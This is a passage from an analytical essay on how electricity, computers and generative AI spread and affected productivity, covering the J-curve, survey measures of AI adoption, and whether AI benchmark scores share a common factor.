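Crocker's figures allow a rough check. If every factory had converted during the 1920s and gained 30%, output per hour would have grown by an extra 2.7% a year, or 1.4% if only half had converted. Annual growth was actually about 4.5 percentage points higher than in the previous decade, so motors could explain roughly a third to three-fifths of the increase. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's 1990 article, puts his own estimate at about half.

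David's estimate depends on counts of "secondary" motors, which he treats as a sign of unit drive, where each machine has its own motor. Ristuccia and Solomou, however, define secondary motors as those that ran on electricity generated inside the factory. If the counts follow that definition, they indicate the source of the power but are weak evidence of unit drive.

The surge was common to all manufacturing industries, according to Ristuccia and Solomou. Electricity's effect on productivity therefore looks more like a synchronized jump than a staggered spread, although the jump came some 40 years after the first factory motors. The benchmark figures are ten years apart, so they cannot show whether the industries sped up in the same year. A surge this broad might also have had a cause other than technology. David and Wright give some of the credit to limits on immigration, which made labour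 scarcer. Richard Langlois, an economist quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4323* (2023), credits American tolerance of "creative destruction", the replacement of old firms and methods by new ones, more than any particular technology.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Ristuccia and Solomou examined 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935 and found at best a moderate link between electricity use and output per worker. This is evidence against a quick, automatic gain, but weaker evidence against a delayed one. According to their figures, Britain, France, Germany and Japan only reached America's 1920 level of electricity use per worker in the mid-1930s. If the gain comes after a country reaches that level, their data end at about the time it would begin.

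### Steam, electricity and information technology

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. For many decades after Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, people used steam mainly in mines. Even in 1870, two-thirds of Britain's steam power was in coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture, according to work by Crafts and Mills that Ristuccia and Solomou cite. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam contributed very little to British growth before 1830 and that its contribution peaked about a century after James Watt's improved engine of the 1760s. Even at that peak, it added less than half a percentage point a year to growth in output per worker.

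Jovanovic and Rousseau compare electricity with information technology, starting each era when the technology reached a 1% share in the median American industry. Electricity reached 1% of horsepower in 1894, the year they give for the opening of the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls. Information technology reached 1% of the capital stock in 1971, when Intel introduced the microprocessor. They end the electricity era around 1930, when adoption levelled off.

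Productivity grew more slowly in both eras than in the decades just before them, and the slowdown was worse in the computer era. Jovanovic and Rousseau take this as evidence that a general-purpose technology disrupts the economy before it helps, but the timing fits that theory poorly. Productivity growth had been falling for more than a decade before 1971, so the microprocessor cannot have started the decline. Electric motors still supplied only 5% of factory power in 1899, so too few factories were converting in the 1890s for the disruption to slow all of manufacturing. Electricity and computers may have done little to prevent these slowdowns, but that is a weaker claim than saying they caused them.

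Electricity also spread more evenly than computers. It reached most manufacturing industries at a similar pace, and the differences between them were widest around 1919. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5% of capital in the leading tenth of sectors, while some other sectors made little use of them until after 1985. But the electricity data cover 15 manufacturing industries and the computer data cover 62 sectors, so some of the contrast probably comes from comparing a narrow group with a broad one.

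### Why computers were slow to show up

David cites estimates that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. He considers three explanations: that statisticians missed the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, and that the gains needed more time.

Productivity growth may have been mismeasured. Statisticians calculate real output by removing price increases from the value of sales. If they overstate inflation, perhaps because they miss improvements in quality, they understate growth. An official commission estimated in the 1990s that the US consumer price index overstated rises in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. David shows that even a correction of that size, applied only to the years after 1966, would leave productivity growth about 0.3 points below its earlier rate. There is also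 no evidence that the error began in 1966.

A measurement error that grew over time could explain more of the slowdown. Output is hard to measure in construction, trade, finance and other services, which grew from about 50% of private output in 1947–1969 to 60% in 1969–1990, but this shift accounts for at most 12% of the slowdown in output per hour. David thinks the flood of new products may matter more, because price indexes tend to miss the steep price falls that follow a product's launch. He estimates that new products could have risen from 9% to 46% of a typical supermarket's stock between the mid-1970s and 1992, but he does not estimate the effect on productivity.

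Another possibility is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%:

0.9% × 17 + 0.7% × 15 ≈ 26% of one percentage point

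An extra quarter of a percentage point of growth a year is useful but easy to miss. The small size of this gain explains why computers did not restore productivity growth, but not why growth had collapsed.

Computers may also have been less useful than their speed suggested. A personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price once training, maintenance and support were included. In the 1980s firms replaced machines designed for a single job, such as word processing, with general-purpose PCs, and David argues that this weakened the link between improvements in computers and performance of particular tasks. Much of the extra speed was used to run larger programs, with new features that many people never used.

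David's preferred explanation is delay. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. He estimated that computers had spread through the economy of the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through factories around 1900. Only 3% of American homes had electric light at that time, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Productivity growth picked up after about 1997, which is consistent with the delay theory. But David warned that the parallel with electricity could not be used to predict whether or when a surge would come.

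### The productivity J-curve

Delay alone can explain why a new technology adds nothing to productivity at first, but not why measured productivity may fall. When a firm retrains its staff and redesigns its work, the national accounts record the cost but not the value of the resulting skills and processes. David pointed out this gap in 2000, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled it in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The title refers to the path of measured productivity, which falls before it rises.

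Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to reorganizing its work around new software, and output drops to 900. Measured output per worker falls 10%, although the ten are creating new procedures that the firm values. Once they return to production, the 100 workers make 1,100 units. Measured productivity has risen 22% from its low point, but part of this gain is a return on the earlier work, which statisticians did not count as investment.

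For the whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

(income share of unmeasured capital × its growth) − (output share of unmeasured investment × its growth)

with both growth rates taken relative to the rest of the economy. Early on, firms increase this spending quickly but have built up little to show for it. If the investment equals 2% of output and grows by 30%, while the capital earns 1% of income and grows by 20%, measured productivity growth is 0.4 points too low. Later the spending levels off while the capital keeps paying. With an investment share of 4% growing by 2%, and a capital share of 6% growing by 8%, measured growth is 0.4 points too high.

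Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from stock prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and equipment would cost, the difference may reflect procedures and skills that are missing from the accounts. After adjusting for such assets related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap had built up evenly over 40 years, it would have added a little under 0.4 points a year to growth, well short of the 1.4-point slowdown that David describes. The estimate also depends on how one interprets stock prices, since a firm may be valuable because it has little competition.

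The J-curve can easily be misused to excuse weak productivity. Weak productivity could mean that firms are investing heavily in reorganization, or that the technology isn't much use to them. Records of how much time firms spend on retraining and redesign would help distinguish the two.

### AI in the 2026 figures

AI has not yet produced a clear surge in American productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the previous two years. That growth is unremarkable, falling between the rates David cites for two earlier periods, about 3% a year from 1950 to 1972 and 0.8% a year from 1988 to 1996.

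AI's economic effects are easier to see in investment than in productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the AI it runs later helps anyone produce more. The hours that the company's customers spend reorganizing their work around AI mostly aren't counted as investment, so a J-curve may be lowering measured productivity.

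A large, fast effect would be visible in national figures, but a slow one could easily be missed. If AI made a tenth of all working hours 20% more productive within a year, output per hour would rise by an extra 2%, roughly doubling its current growth. Spread over ten years, the same gain would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. The 2026 figures are therefore fairly good evidence against a sudden economy-wide gain so far, but weak evidence against a gradual one.

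## How fast people and firms adopt new technologies, including generative AI

A technology shows up in productivity statistics only after many workplaces have it and use it for much of their work. Surveys can measure those two steps separately, and earlier. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and intensity of use is how much of their work they do with it. A firm with one computer counts as an adopter just as a firm with a thousand does, so adoption can be nearly complete while intensity is still low.

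### Arrival and intensity across countries

The longest records of adoption are at the country level. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later World Intellectual Property Organization paper, covers 31 technologies and reports an average lag of 41 years.

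Countries also differ in how much they use a technology once they have it. The working-paper version of *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the two differences, using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. In simplified form, it treats every country's record as a shifted copy of one common curve:

ln y(t) = a + f(t − d)

Here y is the amount of the technology that a country uses in year t, f is the common curve, d is the country's delay and a is its intensity. A late start moves the curve to the right, and low intensity moves it down. These effects can be distinguished because real diffusion curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. If f were a straight line, moving it right would look the same as moving it down. A country with low but fast-growing use probably started late, while one where use has levelled off at a low level has low intensity.

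Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they use technologies has widened. They attribute much of the growth in the income gap to adoption lags in the nineteenth century and to intensity of use in the twentieth. The World Intellectual Property Organization paper estimates that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. New technologies therefore reach poor countries sooner than they once did, but people there do not necessarily get the full benefit sooner.

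AI seems to be spreading unevenly too, although anyone with an internet connection can use a new chatbot within days of its launch. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Some of the apparent acceleration in adoption could come from the way researchers calculate it. Suppose every technology reaches countries at an even pace over 80 years, so the average lag is 40 years. For a technology invented 30 years ago, the countries that have it so far waited 15 years on average. A researcher who averaged over those countries alone would conclude that lags had fallen by more than half, even though the pace of adoption had stayed the same.

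Whether adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve also depends on what researchers count. The share of households with electricity can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off, but the amount of electricity each household uses has no such ceiling. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the standard S-curve once the data include how intensively they are used.

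### A survey that copies the old computer questions

The most useful American source on the adoption of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, is the Real-Time Population Survey. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming designed it to match the government's Current Population Survey, whose interviewers began asking about computers in 1984. The economists could therefore ask about AI in nearly the same words: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

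About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 answer each round of the survey online. They come from a commercial panel, not a random sample, so the economists select and weight respondents to match the population. People who take online surveys may still be unusually keen on technology. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) checked for this by comparing their results with a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew respondents under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in the economists' survey later that year. A few months of growth could easily explain this small gap.

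The first results, published in September 2024 in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, showed that 39.4% of adults used generative AI that August and 28.1% of workers used it for their jobs. By comparison, only 20% of adults used a computer three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and about 20% used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic.

Generative AI's lead over the PC in adoption was mostly outside work. In Bick and colleagues' pooled August and November surveys, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, close to the 25% who used computers at work in 1984. Outside work, 34% of adults used generative AI, compared with about 5% who used a computer at home in 1984.

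Bick and colleagues have since revised these figures upwards. Their current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), estimates that 33.3% of workers used generative AI at work in the summer of 2024, compared with 28.1% in the original report. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts overall use in late 2024 at 45%, compared with about 40% in the earlier draft. It also describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's, while the draft called it "as fast".

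By the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The share had risen in every quarter since late 2024, by about 2.4 percentage points a quarter. The total rise since August 2024 was 12 points in the revised series, though comparing the latest figure with the original August 2024 figure gives 17.

### Where to start the clock

Comparing technologies by age requires a start date for each. Bick and colleagues date each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. They acknowledge that three popular computers went on sale in 1977, and that counting from then would make computer adoption look slower.

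Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use three milestones instead of one. Both work at micro1, which recruits experts to help train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. The dates are public, but micro1's commercial interest in AI is a reason to check the choice of dates.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
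| Electricity | Edison's lamp and Pearl Street power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | – |
| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and two rivals, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| Internet | – | Commercial opening, 1995 | – |
| AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | GPT-2, a text generator, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

Esposito and Zhang conclude that the time from breakthrough to product has fallen from 14 years for electricity to six for computing and AI. They say the time from product to mass standard has stayed at about four years, but they give that figure only for computing and AI.

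The shortening depends on treating Niagara as electricity's first usable product. The Pearl Street station was selling electric light to customers in New York in 1882, three years after Edison's lamp, and using that date instead would reverse the trend. The internet has no breakthrough date here, but its forerunner, ARPANET, carried its first message in 1969, 26 years before the commercial opening. Counting from that message would also break the pattern. GPT-2 is a doubtful product too, since OpenAI published it as research and probably few people used it for their jobs.

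The choice of milestones also determines how much faster generative AI appears to have spread than the computer. In 1993, 46% of workers used computers, almost the same share as used generative AI in spring 2026. The table shows how long each technology took to reach that level.

| Clock starts at | Computers | Generative AI | AI faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 times |
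| First usable product | 16 years | 7.3 years | 2.2 times |
| Mass standard | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 times |

AI spread faster than the computer in every row, so that result is fairly robust. The comparison with the internet is not robust, because it depends on the start date chosen for AI. About 42% of workers used the internet at work in 2001, six years after it opened to commercial traffic. AI took slightly longer to reach a similar share if counted from GPT-2, and much less time if counted from ChatGPT.

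Even for the 1984 computer figure, it is hard to choose a year to count from. The question was about computers in general, so a clerk using a terminal connected to a mainframe could also answer yes. Counting from 1981 therefore attributes some use of older machines to the PC. Businesses had been able to buy transistor computers since 1959, and counting from then, computers took 25 years to reach a quarter of American workers.

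### Why the surveys of AI disagree

Surveys of AI use in the same country and year have given figures from about 10% to 78%. Most of the difference comes from what each survey counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of these surveys, including the Census Bureau's survey of businesses and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls senior managers.

| What the survey counted | Date | Share |
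|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census) | October 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function (Census) | November 2025 | 17% |
| Firms using AI in any business function (Census) | October 2026 | 24% |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs (Bick and colleagues) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers at firms that use large language models (managers' survey) | November 2025 | 54% |
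| Workers at firms that have adopted AI (managers' survey) | November 2025 | 78% |

The Census Bureau's figure for AI use by businesses rose from 10% to 17% in a single month because the Bureau changed its question. The old question covered the use of AI in producing goods or services, so a plumber who used it only to write invoices might have answered no. The new question covers any business function. A chart that joined the two series would show a false jump in adoption.

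The share of firms that have adopted AI is low partly because most firms are small. If 10 firms have 200 workers each and 90 have five each, and nine firms of each size adopt AI, then 18% of firms have adopted it, but 75% of workers are at a firm that has. Many of those workers may not use it. Other workers use free chatbots at firms whose managers would tell the Census Bureau that the firm has no AI.

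Estimates of adoption also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 American workers, nearly half used AI at work at least a few times a year, but about a quarter used it a few times a week and 12% used it daily. Bick and colleagues, whose question also sets no minimum frequency, find a similar total of 45%. When they ask about the previous week, the share in spring 2026 falls to 39.2%, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

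When measured consistently, AI adoption by firms is rising steadily, with no sign of a jump. Fortune (2026) reported that just under 19% of US establishments used AI in March 2026, and that the Census survey forecast was 22.3% for six months later. Esposito and Zhang's figure of 24% for October is slightly above that forecast.

### Trying a chatbot and wiring a house

A sceptic could object that all these comparisons favour AI, because trying a chatbot takes much less commitment than wiring a house. Wiring costs money and changes the building, and a family that has paid for it will probably use the lights every evening. A worker can become an AI user by typing a few questions into a free website. Bick and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that PCs and internet connections were expensive, so equal adoption rates at work need not mean equal benefits. In late 2024, only about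 a third of the workers who used AI for their jobs had used it on every workday of the previous week.

Early adoption of older technologies was often shallow too, as in the electrified factories that kept their old shafts and belts. But the objection does expose a problem in Esposito and Zhang's comparison. They compare the 24% of firms that use AI at all with the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which was about a tenth eight years after Niagara. The electricity figure measures intensity of use, so a closer match would be the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. That share was 6.3% in spring 2026, seven years after GPT-2. By that measure, and counting from GPT-2, AI has no clear lead over electricity.

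The usual reply to the objection is that people are also using the technology more intensively. Bick and colleagues ask users how many days they used generative AI in the previous week and roughly how long they used it each day. The answers are ranges, such as one to four hours, so the economists calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and report the midpoint. Measured this way, the share of working hours involving AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3% in about a year and a half, according to the FRED Blog.

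Users also estimate how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. Their answers imply that AI saved 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026, according to Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). The 2026 figure equals about 52 minutes per 40-hour week for the average worker, including non-users. These figures rely on users' guesses, and time saved on a task does not always lead to extra output.

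Between late 2024 and spring 2026, the share of work hours saved with generative AI rose by 54%, while the share of workers using it rose by 46%. The average user's savings therefore rose only slightly, from about 4.5% of their hours to 4.8%, and measured from early 2025, they fell slightly. These figures give little support to the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, likewise report that the hours each work user spends with AI have stayed flat.

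Average hours among users could stay flat even if experienced workers use AI more, because newcomers may use it less. Suppose 31% of workers use AI for five hours a week. Later, those same workers use it for six hours, and another 14% of workers have started using it for three. The average among users is still about five hours. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to find out whether this is happening. Intensity is clearly rising for the workforce as a whole, but mainly because more people use AI.

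Figures for narrower groups are noisier. In production jobs, which are mostly in factories, the share of hours involving AI rose from 1.9% in late 2024 to 4.6% in spring 2026, according to Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). In between, it went from 5.7% to 3.7% and back to 5.7% over three quarters. Swings that large probably come from small samples.

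### Many occupations, few saturated tasks

National averages cannot show whether AI is reaching different kinds of work at the same time, but a 2026 study by Bick and colleagues comes closer. They surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and asked for each person's exact occupation. They then showed each worker the ten most important tasks for that occupation, based on ratings in a US Labor Department database, and asked which ones they did and which ones generative AI regularly helped with.

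They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but only one in six occupations exceeds 70%. Adoption is much lower for tasks, with only two in five above 20%, fewer than 3% above 50%, and none above 70%. These fractions give more weight to common occupations and tasks.

Adoption can be much higher in an occupation than in any of its tasks because workers use AI for different tasks. If a job had five tasks and each worker had an independent 30% chance of using AI for each one, 83% of workers would use it for at least one. Real choices are not independent, since some people use AI for nearly everything and others for nothing, but the occupation's adoption rate can still exceed the rate for every task. Among computer programmers, 81% use AI, but only 61% use it to read documents for technical information, the task with the highest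 adoption.

These figures allow a version of the synchrony test that uses adoption as the event instead of a bend in a performance trend. Very few people used generative AI at work before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the four-fifths of occupations where adoption is now above 20% must have passed that level within about three and a half years. By that standard, adoption was nearly synchronized. Bick and colleagues found that early computer use was more concentrated in a few occupations than generative AI use.

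The answer is different at a higher threshold, since only two in five occupations have passed 50%, and nobody knows when the others will. More than half of tasks have not reached 20%. The data therefore fit a pattern in which adoption starts fast and broadly, then deepens at different times. We can infer little about performance from these data, because a worker who uses AI for a task may do it no better or faster than before.

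Adoption rates at the extremes are mostly unsurprising, such as 87% among computer research scientists and 5% among animal caretakers. Some rates in between are odd, including 61% for construction equipment operators and 49% for laundry workers. Bick and colleagues included occupations and tasks with as few as 20 responses, so individual figures can be far off. Even a task with no reported users among 20 workers could have a true adoption rate of more than 10%.

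Forecasts of which jobs AI could help with have been only moderately accurate. The best forecast that Bick and colleagues tested accounts for about half of the variation in adoption between occupations. Based on one forecast, they would have expected 61% of medical secretaries to use AI, but only 17% did. They suggest that rules on confidential data and a lack of technical skills hold back adoption in jobs like this.

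In conversation records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the top ten of 332 task categories account for 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues think much of the difference comes from sorting conversations without knowing the user's job. More than 15% of OpenAI conversations fall under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it as a task. A lawyer who edits a contract with AI would appear in the survey under legal drafting. The survey is probably the better guide to how broadly AI is used across occupations, but it misses tasks outside each job's top ten and any AI that people use without noticing.

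### From one task to the next

Differences between tasks account for only 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for a task. When Bick and colleagues also include differences between individuals, the figure rises to 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain little of this increase. The researchers suspect that people learn to use AI for one task and then apply the skill to others, and they tested this idea in three ways.

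Among people who use AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. The average worker does 4.7 tasks. But early users may be keener on technology, which would produce the same gap without any learning from experience.

To reduce that problem, Bick and colleagues used the mix of tasks in each person's job. Someone who has to analyse data has a strong reason to try AI, whatever their attitude to technology. If learning carries over, that person should also be more likely to use AI for unrelated tasks. The researchers calculated how often other people use AI for each worker's remaining tasks, and used this to predict the worker's own use of AI. They estimate that a 10-point rise in use across the other tasks raises use on the remaining one by 5 to 7 points.

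By the same method, workers whose tasks led them to use AI on the job were about 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

Both estimates assume that within a broad group of occupations, people with AI-friendly tasks are not already keener on AI than others. That is questionable, since someone who likes computers may look for a job with more data analysis. Comparing people in the same detailed occupation would be safer, but their tasks are too similar for the method to work well. Employers could also produce part of the effect. A firm that buys AI subscriptions for its analysts makes the tool available for their other tasks, even if the analysts learn nothing that carries over.

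Either explanation would let AI spread between tasks faster than the transistor spread between products. Radio makers could not use the slow transistors that were good enough for hearing aids, but an office worker can often use the same chatbot for several tasks in an afternoon. AI cannot spread this way to tasks that chatbots cannot do. The workers surveyed reported no AI use for driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients or preparing treatment rooms, and more experience with chatbots is unlikely to change that.

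## Whether AI progress moves many measures at once

Surveys show that people use one chatbot for many tasks, but not whether it has improved at them. Test scores better track performance over time. Until about 2020, engineers usually built a separate AI system for each field, and those systems improved at different times. Since then, the leading companies have built general-purpose models that attempt tasks in law, chemistry and programming, so scores in different fields could now move together.

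### Deep learning, one field at a time

Deep learning uses examples to train a neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, until its answers improve. During the 2010s, deep learning overtook older methods in a series of fields. For each field, the table gives the year a deep-learning system clearly beat the best earlier approach on a test or task that mattered to people in that field.

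| Field | Year | Event | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011 | Microsoft researchers cut errors on recorded phone calls by about a third | Transcribed calls |
| Image recognition | 2012 | AlexNet won the ImageNet contest | 1.2 million labelled photographs |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then games against itself |
| Translation | 2016 | Google began replacing its older translation system | Sentences with human translations |
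| Protein structure | 2018 | AlphaFold came first in the field's blind contest | Structures measured in laboratories |
| Weather forecasting | 2023 | GraphCast beat the leading European forecast on about 90% of measures | Some 40 years of past weather |

The dates span 12 years, or six without the earliest and the latest, so AI progress reached these measures at different times. Dating proteins to 2020, when AlphaFold's predictions came close to laboratory accuracy, would change this pattern little.

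The fields shared a method and ever cheaper computing, but little else. Records of Go games don't help forecast the weather, for example. AlphaGo also needed a way to search possible moves, and AlphaFold needed a way to use the evolutionary history of proteins. In image recognition, a neural network of AlexNet's general type had existed since 1998, but the ImageNet database dates only from 2009 and its annual contest from 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Patents show a similar pattern. *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?* (DeSantis, 2024) cites research that found AI patents spreading over two decades into industries as different as transport and structural biology.

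A few fields did improve at about the same time. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots accuracy in object detection, speech recognition and image recognition, and all three turn upwards soon after 2012. In each of these problems a program has to label a raw signal, so engineers could reuse much of the same design. In image recognition, only one or two teams used deep learning in 2012, and almost all teams did a year later.

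### How large was AlexNet's jump?

AlexNet is the usual example of a sudden advance in AI, but it was not far ahead of trend. The best program in the ImageNet contest mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. At the previous rate of 2.4 points a year, its lead was

(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* considers this scale a poor choice, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Using the logarithm of the error rate gives four years, and the reciprocal of the error rate gives six. All three figures are below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

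These figures are fragile because the previous rate comes from a single year of progress. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27.2% of images, the first method would have put AlexNet almost ten years ahead. Later progress is better evidence of AlexNet's importance, since the winning error rate fell by about 40% a year between 2012 and 2015, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a change in the rate of progress than a large discontinuity.

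Chess programs improved more evenly. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates them by playing them against one another on standard hardware, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump equaled four years of progress and came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, at about the same time. Ratings on other lists also jumped that year with no change in hardware, so better software explains part of the rise.

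Even Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov followed a long period of improvement. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The record of the leading programs on the Swedish list shows that a field can pass a famous milestone without a change in its rate of progress. But most of those programs did not use deep learning, so their record provides little evidence about how deep learning spread.

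### What one factor means

General-purpose models make a simultaneous jump across many measures more plausible, because one new model can set records on many tests in a day. Researchers have mostly studied the question by examining correlations between scores on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well on mathematics also do well on chemistry and programming, a single number per model can predict most of the table. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation as possible. For K benchmarks on a common scale, with the same correlation r between every pair, the share of the variation that this factor captures is

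share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With five unrelated benchmarks the share is 20%. It rises to 60% if the correlation is 0.5, and to 90% if it is 0.875.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. In tests of human intelligence, the first factor typically accounts for 40 to 60%. Much of the 90% reflects release dates, since models from 2025 beat models from 2023 on every benchmark. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the analysis on the differences between the scores and the line. The first factor still accounted for 77%. Models that were unusually good at mathematics for their release date tended to be unusually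 good at the other subjects too.

The 77% is much better evidence of a common factor than the 90%, but it probably still includes some of the time trend. If progress sped up on every benchmark in 2024, subtracting a straight-line trend would not remove the speed-up. The sample also mixes large and small models, and a company's cheaper model tends to be worse at everything.

The factor is weaker across a more varied set of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers several dozen benchmarks, including video games, office tasks and questions about videos, and finds that the first factor captures about half the variation. This share may be slightly high because the analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models. A smaller, borderline factor separates models good at long computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The title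 refers to this factor as "Claudiness" because its five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Krakauer also sees signs of growing specialization. The first factor captured 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. After he removed the first factor from the five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he interprets as specialization that the general factor had hidden. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces what remains to nearly cancel out, and this alone produces an average of about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate science,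 and school arithmetic with programming.

### Why the scores might move together

A single factor could mean that models have one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves everything. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" explanation. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both explanations predict roughly the same scores.

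The two explanations have very different implications for takeoff. If the deep explanation is right, one research advance could improve many fields without further work in each. If the contingent one is right, the common cause is developers' budgets, and a field that nobody pays to improve will fall behind. Epoch AI treats the Claude factor as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, although that training might also carry over to other work.

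A new test unlike anything in the training data could help settle the matter. If the deep explanation is right, scores on that test should follow the general factor. But a fair test is hard to choose, because outsiders do not know what the training data contain, and the benchmarks that attract the most attention tend to be those on which leading models do badly.

### Scores can correlate without jumping

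Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection, but warns that comparing models from a wide range of years raises such figures. These correlations do not show that scores jump at the same time.

Epoch AI's index of general capability helps to show the difference. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by comparing them wherever the same models have taken several of them. In simplified form, a model with capability C gets this score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

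score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that capability starts at 0 and rises by 10 points a year, that a is 0.2, and that three benchmarks have difficulties of 20, 30 and 50. Models reach 50% on them in years 2, 3 and 5. On each benchmark, the score takes about 2.2 years to climb from 10% to 90%. One factor explains every score in this example, but each score rises gradually, and the first and last benchmarks reach 50% three years apart.

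Real benchmarks behave somewhat like this. Krakauer found that they approached their ceilings at different times, and that scores rose by 9 points a year in general knowledge but by 34 in competition mathematics. A steep rise on one benchmark over a year or two can look like a breakthrough to someone who follows only that benchmark.

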